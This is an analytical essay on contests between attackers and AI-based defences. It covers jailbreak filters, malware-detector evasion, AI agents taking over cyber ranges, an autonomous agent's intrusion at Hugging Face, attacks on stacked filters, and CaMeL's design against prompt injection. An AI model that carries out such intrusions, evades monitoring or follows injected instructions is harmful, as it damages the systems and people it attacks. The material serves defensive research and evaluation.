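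None of this affects an attacker who practises out of the defender's sight, for example on a purchased copy of the product, like the group whose private malware lab Sophos found. Chen and colleagues say their detector cannot detect such preparation, and suggest adding training that makes a model more resistant to inputs prepared on other models. An attacker without a copy can train a substitute, but this usually requires sending the real system some queries that it will flag. Monitoring and penalties are therefore likely to work better for a detector that runs only on the defender's own servers than for one that anybody can buy and install.

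## Who gains when both sides keep learning?

The side that moves last has the advantage, because it can study what the other side has done. A defence that never changes therefore favours the attacker. A defender who keeps updating can regain much of the advantage, but only if the updates come quickly and stop more than the attacks that prompted them.

Spam filtering was an early contest in which both sides kept learning. Dalvi and colleagues recall that simple filters worked well until spammers learned to disguise their messages. Developers changed their filters to catch the tricks, and spammers switched to new ones. Most tests of AI-based defences cover only one step of such a contest, because researchers keep the defence fixed while the attacker adapts to it. If a company retrains its detector every week, the contest becomes a repeated game, and the outcome depends on how fast and how well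 each side adapts to the other.

### Three models of the contest

Dalvi and colleagues analysed a game between a spammer and the owner of a spam filter. The owner gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake and from each feature of a message that the filter measures. The spammer gains when spam gets through and loses from every change made to it. The owner first trains the filter as if nobody were trying to fool it. The spammer then works out which changes would get each message through at the smallest loss, and the owner responds with a filter designed to account for those changes.

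The spammer alters a message x into x′ only if the changes cost less than they earn:

W(x, x′) < U(allowed) − U(blocked)

W is the total cost of the changes, and U is what the message is worth to the spammer in each case. Suppose a message that gets through earns two cents more than a blocked one, and each added word costs half a cent in lost sales. The spammer will then add up to three words, but won't alter a message that needs five. The owner can therefore deter the spammer by making evasion cost more than it earns, even if evasion remains possible.

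In the researchers' spam experiments, a filter designed to account for the spammer's response could do much better than an ordinary one. But they mainly studied a single round in which each side knew the other's costs. They also concluded that it is generally impractical to compute a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own, because there are too many strategies to compare. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2^1,048,576 ways to divide the possible messages into allowed and blocked.

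Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model the owner as a leader who commits to a filter and the spammer as a follower who reacts to it. Each side wants to minimise its own losses. If L(w, a) is the owner's loss when filter w meets reply a, and a*(w) is the spammer's best reply to w, the owner should choose the filter that minimises

L(w, a*(w))

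This turns training into one optimisation inside another, since the owner has to predict a new reply for every filter under consideration.

Suppose one filter looks for certain sales phrases and catches 95% of today's spam, while another looks for links to shops and catches 80%. Spammers can reword the phrases, which cuts the first filter's catch rate to 10%, but they can't sell anything without a link. An owner who expects spammers to adapt therefore picks the second filter, even though the first catches more of today's spam. The model assumes that the spammer knows the filter completely. This is pessimistic because email providers keep their filters secret, although spammers can learn much about them by probing.

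Neither model says much about timing, which is the subject of a third. van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, describe a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of something, such as a server or a password. Either player can take control at any moment by paying a fixed cost. The attacker does this by breaking in, and the defender by reinstalling the server or changing the password. Neither sees the other's moves, so a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's payoff is

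benefit = share of time in control − cost per move × moves per day

where a cost of 1 equals the value of one day's control.

In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals without knowing the other's timing. At equilibrium, the player with the higher cost per move gets no net benefit. Suppose a reinstallation costs the defender 0.1 and a break-in costs the attacker 1. The defender then reinstalls the server every two days, and the attacker breaks in every 20 days. The attacker controls the server 5% of the time but spends exactly what that control is worth. If the defender moved slightly more often, the attacker would lose money at any pace, so it would do best to stop.

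An attacker who can see when the defender last moved is harder to drive out, because they can break in immediately after each reinstallation. The defender in this example would then have to reinstall more than once a day. The defender can remove this advantage by moving at suitably random intervals. Van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to make moves as easy as possible, for instance by running servers as virtual machines that they can quickly replace with clean copies.

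FlipIt assumes that every defensive move restores full control. A password change does this by making the stolen password useless, but a retrained detector may still let the old bypass through. The defender also needs to know that something went wrong. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) finds that a defender who updates a classifier after feedback on each decision can do nearly as well as one who used the best fixed strategy from the start. In practice, much of that feedback is missing, because the defender gets none for bypasses that go unnoticed.

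### How long a defence stays broken

A simple calculation shows how the speed of each side affects the outcome. Suppose attackers find a new bypass on average 1/r days after the defender closes the last one, and the defender takes t days to close it. Each cycle lasts 1/r + t days, and the system is exposed for t of them. The share of time for which it is exposed is therefore

t / (1/r + t) = rt / (1 + rt)

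If attackers need ten days to find a bypass (r = 0.1) and the defender needs five days to close it (t = 5), the system is exposed a third of the time. If attackers need only one day (r = 1), it is exposed five sixths of the time. To get back to one third, the defender has to close each bypass within half a day. The share of time exposed depends only on the product rt, so if attackers search ten times as fast, the defender has to make repairs ten times as fast to keep that share the same.

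This assumes that attackers start looking for the next bypass only after the defender closes the last one, but serious attackers would probably keep searching. If they find bypasses at random times, at an average rate of r per day, and each one works for t days, the system is exposed for a fraction 1 − e^(−rt) of the time.

| Attackers find a bypass every | Defender closes it in | Exposed if attackers wait | Exposed if attackers keep searching |
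|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days | 33% | 39% |
| 1 day | 5 days | 83% | 99% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 33% | 39% |

Both versions assume that r and t stay the same on average, so that a repair makes the next bypass neither easier nor harder to find. They also measure time rather than harm. A bypass that one careful spy uses for a month may do less damage, or far more, than one that a thousand criminals use for an hour.

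The repair time t starts when an attacker finds the bypass, not when the defender learns of it. Cylance sent out a patch three days after Skylight published a bypass of Cylance's antivirus product, but a criminal who had found the same bypass would have kept it secret. Many defenders would gain more from finding bypasses sooner than from fixing them faster. If the defender in the first example spends four of the five days noticing the problem, even an instant repair would cut exposure only from 33% to 29%.

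### Do repairs generalise?

A repair helps much more if it also stops attacks the defender hasn't seen yet, because attackers then need longer to find the next bypass. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, such as writing the request in a cipher or leading up to it over several messages. A language model tried to write 1,000 imitations of each example that made other harmful requests. The researchers then trained a filter on these imitations and on harmless messages.

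The updated filter cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of variants of each kind, such as using Morse code instead of a simpler cipher, by 93.6%, so the update also helped against attacks that differed from those that had prompted it. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless messages than before.

The imitations were responsible for much of this improvement. Jailbreaks and their variants succeeded 12% of the time on average against a filter trained on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% against one trained on all the imitations as well. The type of filter also mattered. Fixed text patterns, which a language model wrote to match the jailbreaks, worked well against the original kinds but considerably less well against the variants, a familiar weakness of signatures.

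However, the experiment is a static test of the updated filter, because the researchers chose the variants themselves and nobody searched for a way past it. Peng and colleagues accept that attackers who know how the updates work might design jailbreaks to exploit them. They also assume that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. Their approach suits misuse that takes many answers, because the company can step in before much harm is done, but it is poorly suited to misuse where one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

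McFadden and colleagues ran a much longer contest and retrained the attacker as well. Their attack on Android malware detectors uses reinforcement learning to choose pieces of harmless code to insert into a malicious app. To harden a detector, they trained a new attacker against it in each of 15 rounds, then added the altered apps that had evaded the detector to its training data and retrained it. The attacker had full (white-box) access to the detector, since a company hardening its own detector can give its testers that access.

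After 15 rounds of training, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 9.9% of the time on average across seven detectors. A second attack, which the researchers had not used in the training, succeeded 16.3% of the time. Hardening the detectors against the second attack instead worked much less well. That attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 62.4% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to the second attack's lack of variety. It always picks whichever change helps most at that moment, so it keeps producing similar examples, and the detectors learn to block only a few routes.

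New weaknesses also became harder to find as the rounds went on. With the same amount of training each round, the attacker's number of new successful apps collapsed after five rounds, so the researchers doubled its training every five rounds. If outside attackers face a similar increase in difficulty, each round of hardening makes the next bypass take more work.

But the protection nearly disappeared when the attacker had new code to insert. In a separate test, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the available pieces of code. An attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but access to the full set raised that to 91.3%. The detectors had apparently learned to catch malware disguised with those particular pieces without learning much about what makes an app malicious. Real attackers can easily get new code by taking it from any harmless app.

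Hardening also made the detectors somewhat worse at detecting ordinary malware, lowering their F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month. The F1 score combines the share of malicious apps caught with the share of alarms that are real. Over three years, all the detectors got much worse unless the researchers updated them, because both malware and ordinary apps changed. The next table shows how well different kinds of updating worked against an attacker that saw only the detectors' verdicts.

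| How the researchers maintained the detector | Average F1 score over three years | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining on new apps | 49.8 | 88.5% |
| Hardening once, no updates | 29.5 | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then monthly retraining on new apps | 47.9 | 20.6% |
| Monthly retraining that also includes newly altered malware | 49.0 | 0.8% |

Ordinary retraining helped with new apps but barely slowed the attacker. It also undid some of the earlier hardening, raising the attack success rate from 0.4% to 20.6%. A company that updates its detector every month therefore has to repeat its attack tests every month, or it may reopen old weaknesses without noticing.

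The attacker in this table was trained once and used unchanged for the whole period, so the 0.8% in the last row would probably rise if the attacker kept learning. A white-box version of the same fixed attacker succeeded only 0.1% of the time against the hardened detectors, compared with 9.9% in the main test, where the attacker could practise on them without limit.

These experiments suggest that a repair usually protects against attacks similar to the ones that prompted it, especially if the defender trains on many varied examples. It is much less effective against kinds of changes that the training didn't include. One-off training did not protect the guards that Nasr and colleagues tested, but repeated training seems to help as long as the attackers used in training are at least as inventive as the real ones.

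### Searching before the attacker does

A defender who waits for attacks can repair a weakness only after someone has used it. The alternative is to look for weaknesses first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model this for zero-days, software flaws that attackers know about and the people responsible for fixing them don't. The system has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and neither can find more than N. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

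min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

When both sides invest more in finding flaws, the attacker benefits first and the defender later. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and both sides put in the same effort. If each finds ten at random, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender has missed, because two small random samples overlap little. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. After that, the overlap grows faster than the attacker's total. The expected number is back to nine when each side has found 90, and it reaches zero once the defender has found all 100.

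The model covers only one round and assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may find many of the same flaws whoever runs them, which would favour the defender. In the extreme case where both sides use identical tools and find the same 50 flaws, the attacker is left with none instead of 25. New flaws favour the attacker, since a company that adds them faster than it finds them never reaches the stage that favours the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

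*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result matters only if companies spend money on defence. If attackers buy better tools and a small company does nothing, the attackers gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats the balance as unsettled, because a tool that finds flaws for defenders may find them for criminals too.

A British case from 2026 shows that searching code for weaknesses has become cheap. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to search their published code. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. One flaw would have let an outsider run commands on a system that supported an important government service by posting a comment. The teams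 fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar with a test copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a model with an ordinary researcher's access found a five-step route to other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding the route cost less than £150 in model use, and the whole two-week project cost less than £1,000.

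Neither price includes staff time, which was the largest cost. At AISI, asking a model to read the source code took little effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious problems. But many of these were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and only experienced engineers could tell which. This method ended up taking more staff time than the others. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre similarly warns that models produce possible findings far faster than people can check them, and that teams still have to fix whatever they confirm. A finding doesn't reduce t in the exposure model until the problem is fixed.

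Defenders still have advantages when they search first. They can read private code, give the model an insider's access and fix the flaws it finds. They can also test whether their alerting systems detect the search. AISI found that one basic commercial system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, such as repeated attempts to obtain login credentials. An attacker would have found that information just as useful. The advantage is smaller for published code, since anyone with a similar model can search it, so defenders have to find the flaws before attackers do.

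Both British cases concerned ordinary software and its settings, and searching first may work less well for learned detectors. A program has a limited number of flaws, and fixing one usually removes it for good, whereas a detector may have a practically unlimited number of bypasses, and retraining may close some while opening others. McFadden and colleagues' attacker regained nearly all its success just by using more pieces of code. A detector that judges files by features an attacker can easily change may therefore never reach Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, in which the defender has found almost everything. Searching is still worthwhile because it makes the next bypass harder to find.

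### Publishing or withholding a bypass

Someone who finds a bypass has to decide whom to tell. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code tends to help defenders more than attackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of them can fix them. In Swire's account, an army has no such reason to publish a map of its land mines, because outsiders can teach it little about where to put them.

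A bypass of an AI-based defence partly resembles both. As with software, the developer can repair the defence after learning of the bypass. But the repair may be incomplete, and in the meantime the publication shows attackers how to get past the defence. Attackers do reuse tricks they come across, as malware writers did when they copied FRUITSHELL's comment.

How much publication helps depends partly on whether attackers would have found the bypass anyway. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the same software flaw as a defender. If that is also true of bypasses, publication mostly gives attackers methods they would not have found themselves. But some weaknesses of learned detectors are easy to find independently. Anyone who ran a search like the one by Xu and colleagues against the same PDF detector would probably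 have discovered that adding a page of text helps evade it.

Suppose one criminal group has a bypass and would use it for 100 days if nobody reported it. If publishing the bypass leads to a repair within five days but lets other groups use it until then, total use (the number of groups multiplied by the days each uses it) increases only if more than 20 groups use it. If no criminals have the bypass yet, publishing it may do more harm than good even if the repair is fast. Reporting it privately to the developer is better in both cases, provided the developer acts on the report. Peng and colleagues recommend encouraging such reports and paying for them through bug bounties, because a company can respond quickly only to jailbreaks it knows about.

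If a bypass is reported only to the developer, the developer may ignore it. Customers won't know to add other protection or choose another product, and other developers won't know to check their own defences for the same weakness. The usual compromise in software security is to tell the developer first and publish after a fixed period. This should work for detectors and guards that run as online services, because the developer can update them for everyone at once.

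It works less well for a model that people have already downloaded, because many copies will never get the fix. In that case, a researcher can describe the type of attack and how often it succeeded without releasing text that anyone could paste in. A skilled attacker could probably reconstruct the attack from the description, as researchers often do from one another's papers, but withholding the text would stop attackers who can only copy.

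## What changes when AI agents do the probing?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a command line, to pursue a goal with little or no human help. Agents make attempts cheaper, keep trying for days, work on many targets at once, and form and test their own ideas about how a system works. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two models had repeatedly taken over a well-secured test network. But no security team was watching that network, and there is much less evidence that agents can avoid detection.

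### What an agent alters

Attackers could already make thousands of attempts overnight, but only if each attempt was the same kind of step, such as changing a file and submitting it for a score. Breaking into a company's network takes many different steps, which used to require a skilled person. An agent replaces much of that person's time with computing time, which cost around $10 an hour in AISI's December test.

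Attacks by AI agents are also getting cheaper. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI, found that GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks cost substantially less than those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even at the same price per token. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, warns in iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* that it is no longer safe to assume hostile groups are many months behind the leading developers, because capable models are rapidly becoming cheaper to run.

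Using an AI agent lowers c₀, the base cost of a query in the cost formula that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed, but not c_flagged, the penalty for a flagged query. The agent still loses its access if an alarm leads someone to disconnect it, however little the attempt cost.

Because each attempt costs little, an agent can persist with approaches that a person would abandon. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model was still making progress on a simulated attack when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, argues in an SC Media column that persistence was the main strength of the agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He accepts that a capable person could have found the same flaws, but says no person could have kept going through thousands of failed actions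 for days.

An attacker can also run several copies of an agent. Copies aimed at the same company are not fully independent attempts, because they meet the same obstacles and an alarm about one may help the defender find the others. But the copies can share the work. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites a team of agents that outperformed nine of ten human testers on a university network with 8,000 machines.

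The biggest change may be how attackers choose their next attempt. The search programs that beat PDF scanners and language-model guards relied on scores that showed which attempts had come close. Intruders in a network seldom get anything like a score. An agent can instead read an error message, guess what it reveals about the system, and choose a next step to test that guess. Models were poor at this until recently. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% on multi-step attacks.

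### From an undefended network to a hardened one

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attack and defence. In April 2026, it used The Last Ones, a small company network with a built-in attack route of 32 steps. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the route. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete the route.

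The Last Ones range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and planned to test models on harder ranges.

The hardest so far is Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, which quotes AISI's technical report, describes three separately managed parts for corporate systems, administration and research. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection (security software on individual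 computers) ran automatically. AISI planted no route through the network. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would find one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Each model started with a computer that had common hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. The model's goal was to gain control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models no further guidance and no internet access.

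| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut short another run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models cost roughly $10 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

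GPT-6.2 Astra took over this network in all twelve runs, which leaves little doubt that it can usually do so from the same starting position. But we can't estimate from these runs what share of other networks it could take over.

AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined findings from different systems. They also built or repaired their own tools. This behaviour, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, helps explain how the models succeeded without a planted weakness.

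### Why Zero Energy does not measure evasion

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no security team or AI system responded to alarms. A model could set off any number of them and continue unless the software itself blocked its actions. The test shows that this protection alone did not stop the two models, though it may have detected them.

A security team that responds to alarms makes repeated attempts risky for an agent. Suppose each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading the team to disconnect the agent, independently of the others. An agent that needs 100 actions would finish about 90% of the time, but one that needs 3,000 would finish only about 5% of the time. If nobody responded, both would finish. The real chance per action could be much lower, since the team has to pick out the agent's actions from many false alarms, but the median run of 15 hours would give the team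 plenty of time to do so.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, draws the same distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, and don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

A setup error further limits the result. AISI meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network and first break into machines facing the outside world. But a mistake in a router's settings let them fake connections from inside and reach protected services directly, so they effectively skipped the first stage of the attack, though they still had no login details. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", which is common in security tests because intruders often get a foothold. In the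 next version, it plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately and isolate the network better.

Other conditions helped the models. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The computers had no updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow, so a model did not have to, for example, find and remove valuable data or keep its access for weeks.

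But some features of Zero Energy probably made it harder to attack than a typical company network. It had no ordinary users for the models to deceive and no forgotten, outdated systems. Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many real networks. Help Net Security quotes him as saying it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, so the test did not measure attacks on those.

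AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. "Floor" is a reasonable description of how well the models can find a route through this particular network from inside, but it doesn't apply to a monitored network or an attack from outside, because the models weren't tested on either.

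AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. A criminal using the public versions would have to get past both those safeguards and the developer's monitoring. Downloadable models remove both obstacles. AISI found that recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Haigh expects downloadable models comparable to Astra to be available during 2027.

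### Separate tests of evasion

Irregular tested evasion directly, but in short tasks rather than as part of a full attack. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's three sets of tests. The last three rows cover areas within a single set of 22 short tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware, 226 tasks | 15% | 38% |
| Multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
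| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at multi-stage attacks but hardly better at evasion. This is weak evidence that agents are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding. There were only 22 short tasks across three areas, so a few tasks determine the evasion score.

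The 52% also understates what an attacker could do if retrying carried no penalty. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. It always succeeded in the other two areas, so both unsolved tasks must have been evasion tasks, and it solved every other evasion task at least once. On a watched network, though, a failed evasion attempt could itself set off the alarm.

Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets and that neither model solved any task in the hardest group. This may still be consistent with the Zero Energy result. Irregular's hardest tests involved particular products with no planted flaws, whereas an intruder in a network can look for the weakest of many systems and combine small weaknesses in several of them.

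### Tests with AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent on several cyber ranges, then repeated some of the attacks with another AI agent defending the network. The defender could tighten settings, look for the intruder and respond during the attack.

The researchers tried three ways of deploying defenders on MHBench, an open collection of simulated networks. They put one defender at a point on the attacker's likely path, a separate defender on every machine, or one defender in control of all the machines. On the two networks in the table, the attacker tried to collect flags, pieces of hidden data that prove it has reached a machine. The MHBench row gives the result for the most effective deployment.

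| Network | Attacker's result with no defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Two MHBench networks, with 6 and 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 machines taken over | None |
| Company network exercise | 11 of 13 machines taken over | About 6 |

On the company network, the defender also slowed the attacker by a factor of three. The defender in these results was Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also tried alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. It detected the attacker on the company network ten times as fast as Opus did and removed malware that Opus left in place. But it didn't replace the stolen login details and it locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

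Fast detection was therefore not enough. In the exposure model from the previous section, the repair time t ends only when the attacker loses access, so detecting an intruder barely shortens t if the stolen passwords still work.

These results probably overstate how well the defenders did. The MHBench attacks lasted only 60 minutes, while even the fastest Zero Energy run took more than five hours, so an agent that fails within an hour might succeed with more time. The success measures also counted flags and machines lost but not whether a company could still use its network, so a defender that switched everything off would get a perfect score. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, or for CYBER RANGES, which sells security exercises, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI defenders and more demanding ranges are worth having.

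Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult, because better models improve both attack and defence. This is plausible, but it depends on both sides having similar models. Many companies have no AI defender, and those that choose a weaker one may fail as the smaller model did. In earlier contests where AI agents attacked and defended at the same time, there was no statistically significant difference between the two sides, although those networks were much simpler.

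### The intrusion at Hugging Face

None of these tests included a human security team, but Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had one when intruders broke in during July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's servers. It then stole login details and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

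Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of roughly one every 22 seconds. The agent spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems.

An AI-based defence detected the attack. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in security records, and several of its signals together revealed the intrusion. Persistence can therefore work against an attacking agent, because a defender who misses any single action may still notice a pattern across thousands.

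But the detection did not stop the agent from spreading. Hugging Face said in its statement on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the last recovered action dates from Monday 13 July, so the detection seems to have come late in the attack. The company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its earlier response was too slow at weekends.

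Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing rules are designed to detect the kinds of behaviour the agent showed. That is believable, since stealing login details and moving between servers are familiar steps in an intrusion. However, Elastic matched its rules to the attack afterwards. Judging how well they would have worked would require knowing how many other alarms they would have raised that weekend and whether anyone would have acted on the right one.

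Hugging Face also used AI agents to investigate the attack. They went through more than 17,000 recorded events, worked out their order, identified which login details the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. But it had the attacker's own log of actions, which few victims obtain. A company that had to piece the attack together from its own records might need much longer.

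Hugging Face began the analysis with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code. The guardrails could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen login details in the log from leaving the company. It advises other organisations to have such a model tested and ready before an attack, since finding one during an attack gives the intruder more time.

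## What still protects a system once its detector is beaten?

If an attacker gets past one detector, another may still catch the attack, or limits on what the system can do may keep the harm small. Extra detectors often add less protection than you would expect from their number, because attackers can beat them one at a time. Limits are more dependable because they don't rely on recognising the attack, but they also prevent some useful work.

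### Several detectors in a row

An attacker gains even more from knowing which filter stopped an attempt when there are three filters rather than two. If the filters are independent and each lets through 1% of attempts, an attacker who learns only whether an attempt got through all three needs about a million attempts on average, since 0.01³ is one in a million. An attacker who knows which filter stopped each attempt can beat them one at a time, which takes about 100 attempts per filter, or 300 in total, provided the tricks that beat each filter still work when combined in one message.

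Real filters rarely fail independently. For most of the malicious PDFs that Xu and colleagues altered, the versions that got past the Hidost scanner also got past PDFrate. Using PDFrate as a second check would therefore have caught few of the files that Hidost missed.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested a small chatbot model with one filter for users' requests and another for the model's answers. They set the filters so that the system refused 15% of harmless requests, which they considered impractically high for most uses. With the best filters, an attack that only rephrased requests never succeeded on a set of clearly harmful ones. An attack that targeted the components one at a time, using information about which one had blocked each attempt, succeeded 71% of the time.

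The researchers also prepared an attack on a substitute set of filters and used it on the real ones. The attack succeeded 33% of the time, with only 40 rephrasings of each request. Hiding which filter blocked a message multiplies the attacker's work by more than 3,000 in the example above, but an attacker with a good substitute can avoid much of it. The 33% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose their best attacks by testing them on the target's individual filters, which an outsider usually couldn't do.

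McKenzie and colleagues still recommend hiding which filter blocked a request. A developer can make all refusals look alike, and can run every request through all the filters so that the response time doesn't reveal which one it was. The filters also gave some protection even against the strongest attack, which succeeded less often than simple rephrasing did on the unguarded model.

### Limiting the damage

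Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. An email assistant that can write drafts but not send them can't forward private files to a stranger, even if it follows an attacker's injected instructions. The UK's NCSC also recommends giving AI agents temporary login details and removing extra access as soon as a task is finished, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

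Limits on what an assistant can do reduce the loss from each successful attack, but not the number of successful attacks. Suppose ten injections get past a filter and each can make an assistant pay out £5,000, for a possible loss of £50,000. A £50 payment limit cuts that loss to £500. To achieve the same reduction without the limit, a better filter would have to stop 99% of the attacks that got past the first one.

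But many useful assistants have to read outside text and act on the user's behalf. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an assistant has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. According to the paper, general-purpose assistants built on current language models probably can't reliably guarantee this, so it recommends designs that restrict what an assistant can do.

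### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known such design, which separates the user's commands from untrusted data. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

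1. A privileged model reads the request, but not the email, and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns Bob's address. It has no tools, so it can't carry out a command hidden in the email.
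4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

Willison proposed the two separate models in 2023. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that separating them isn't enough, because a hidden command could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then run exactly as the privileged model wrote it, but send the message to the wrong person. The labels and policies are meant to prevent this.

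*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first part of CaMeL's guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add actions that the program doesn't contain. If the program never deletes a file, no email can make the assistant delete one, however many versions the attacker tries. The second part is that the interpreter enforces the policies, so the protection it gives depends on how good those policies are.

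### What the guarantee costs

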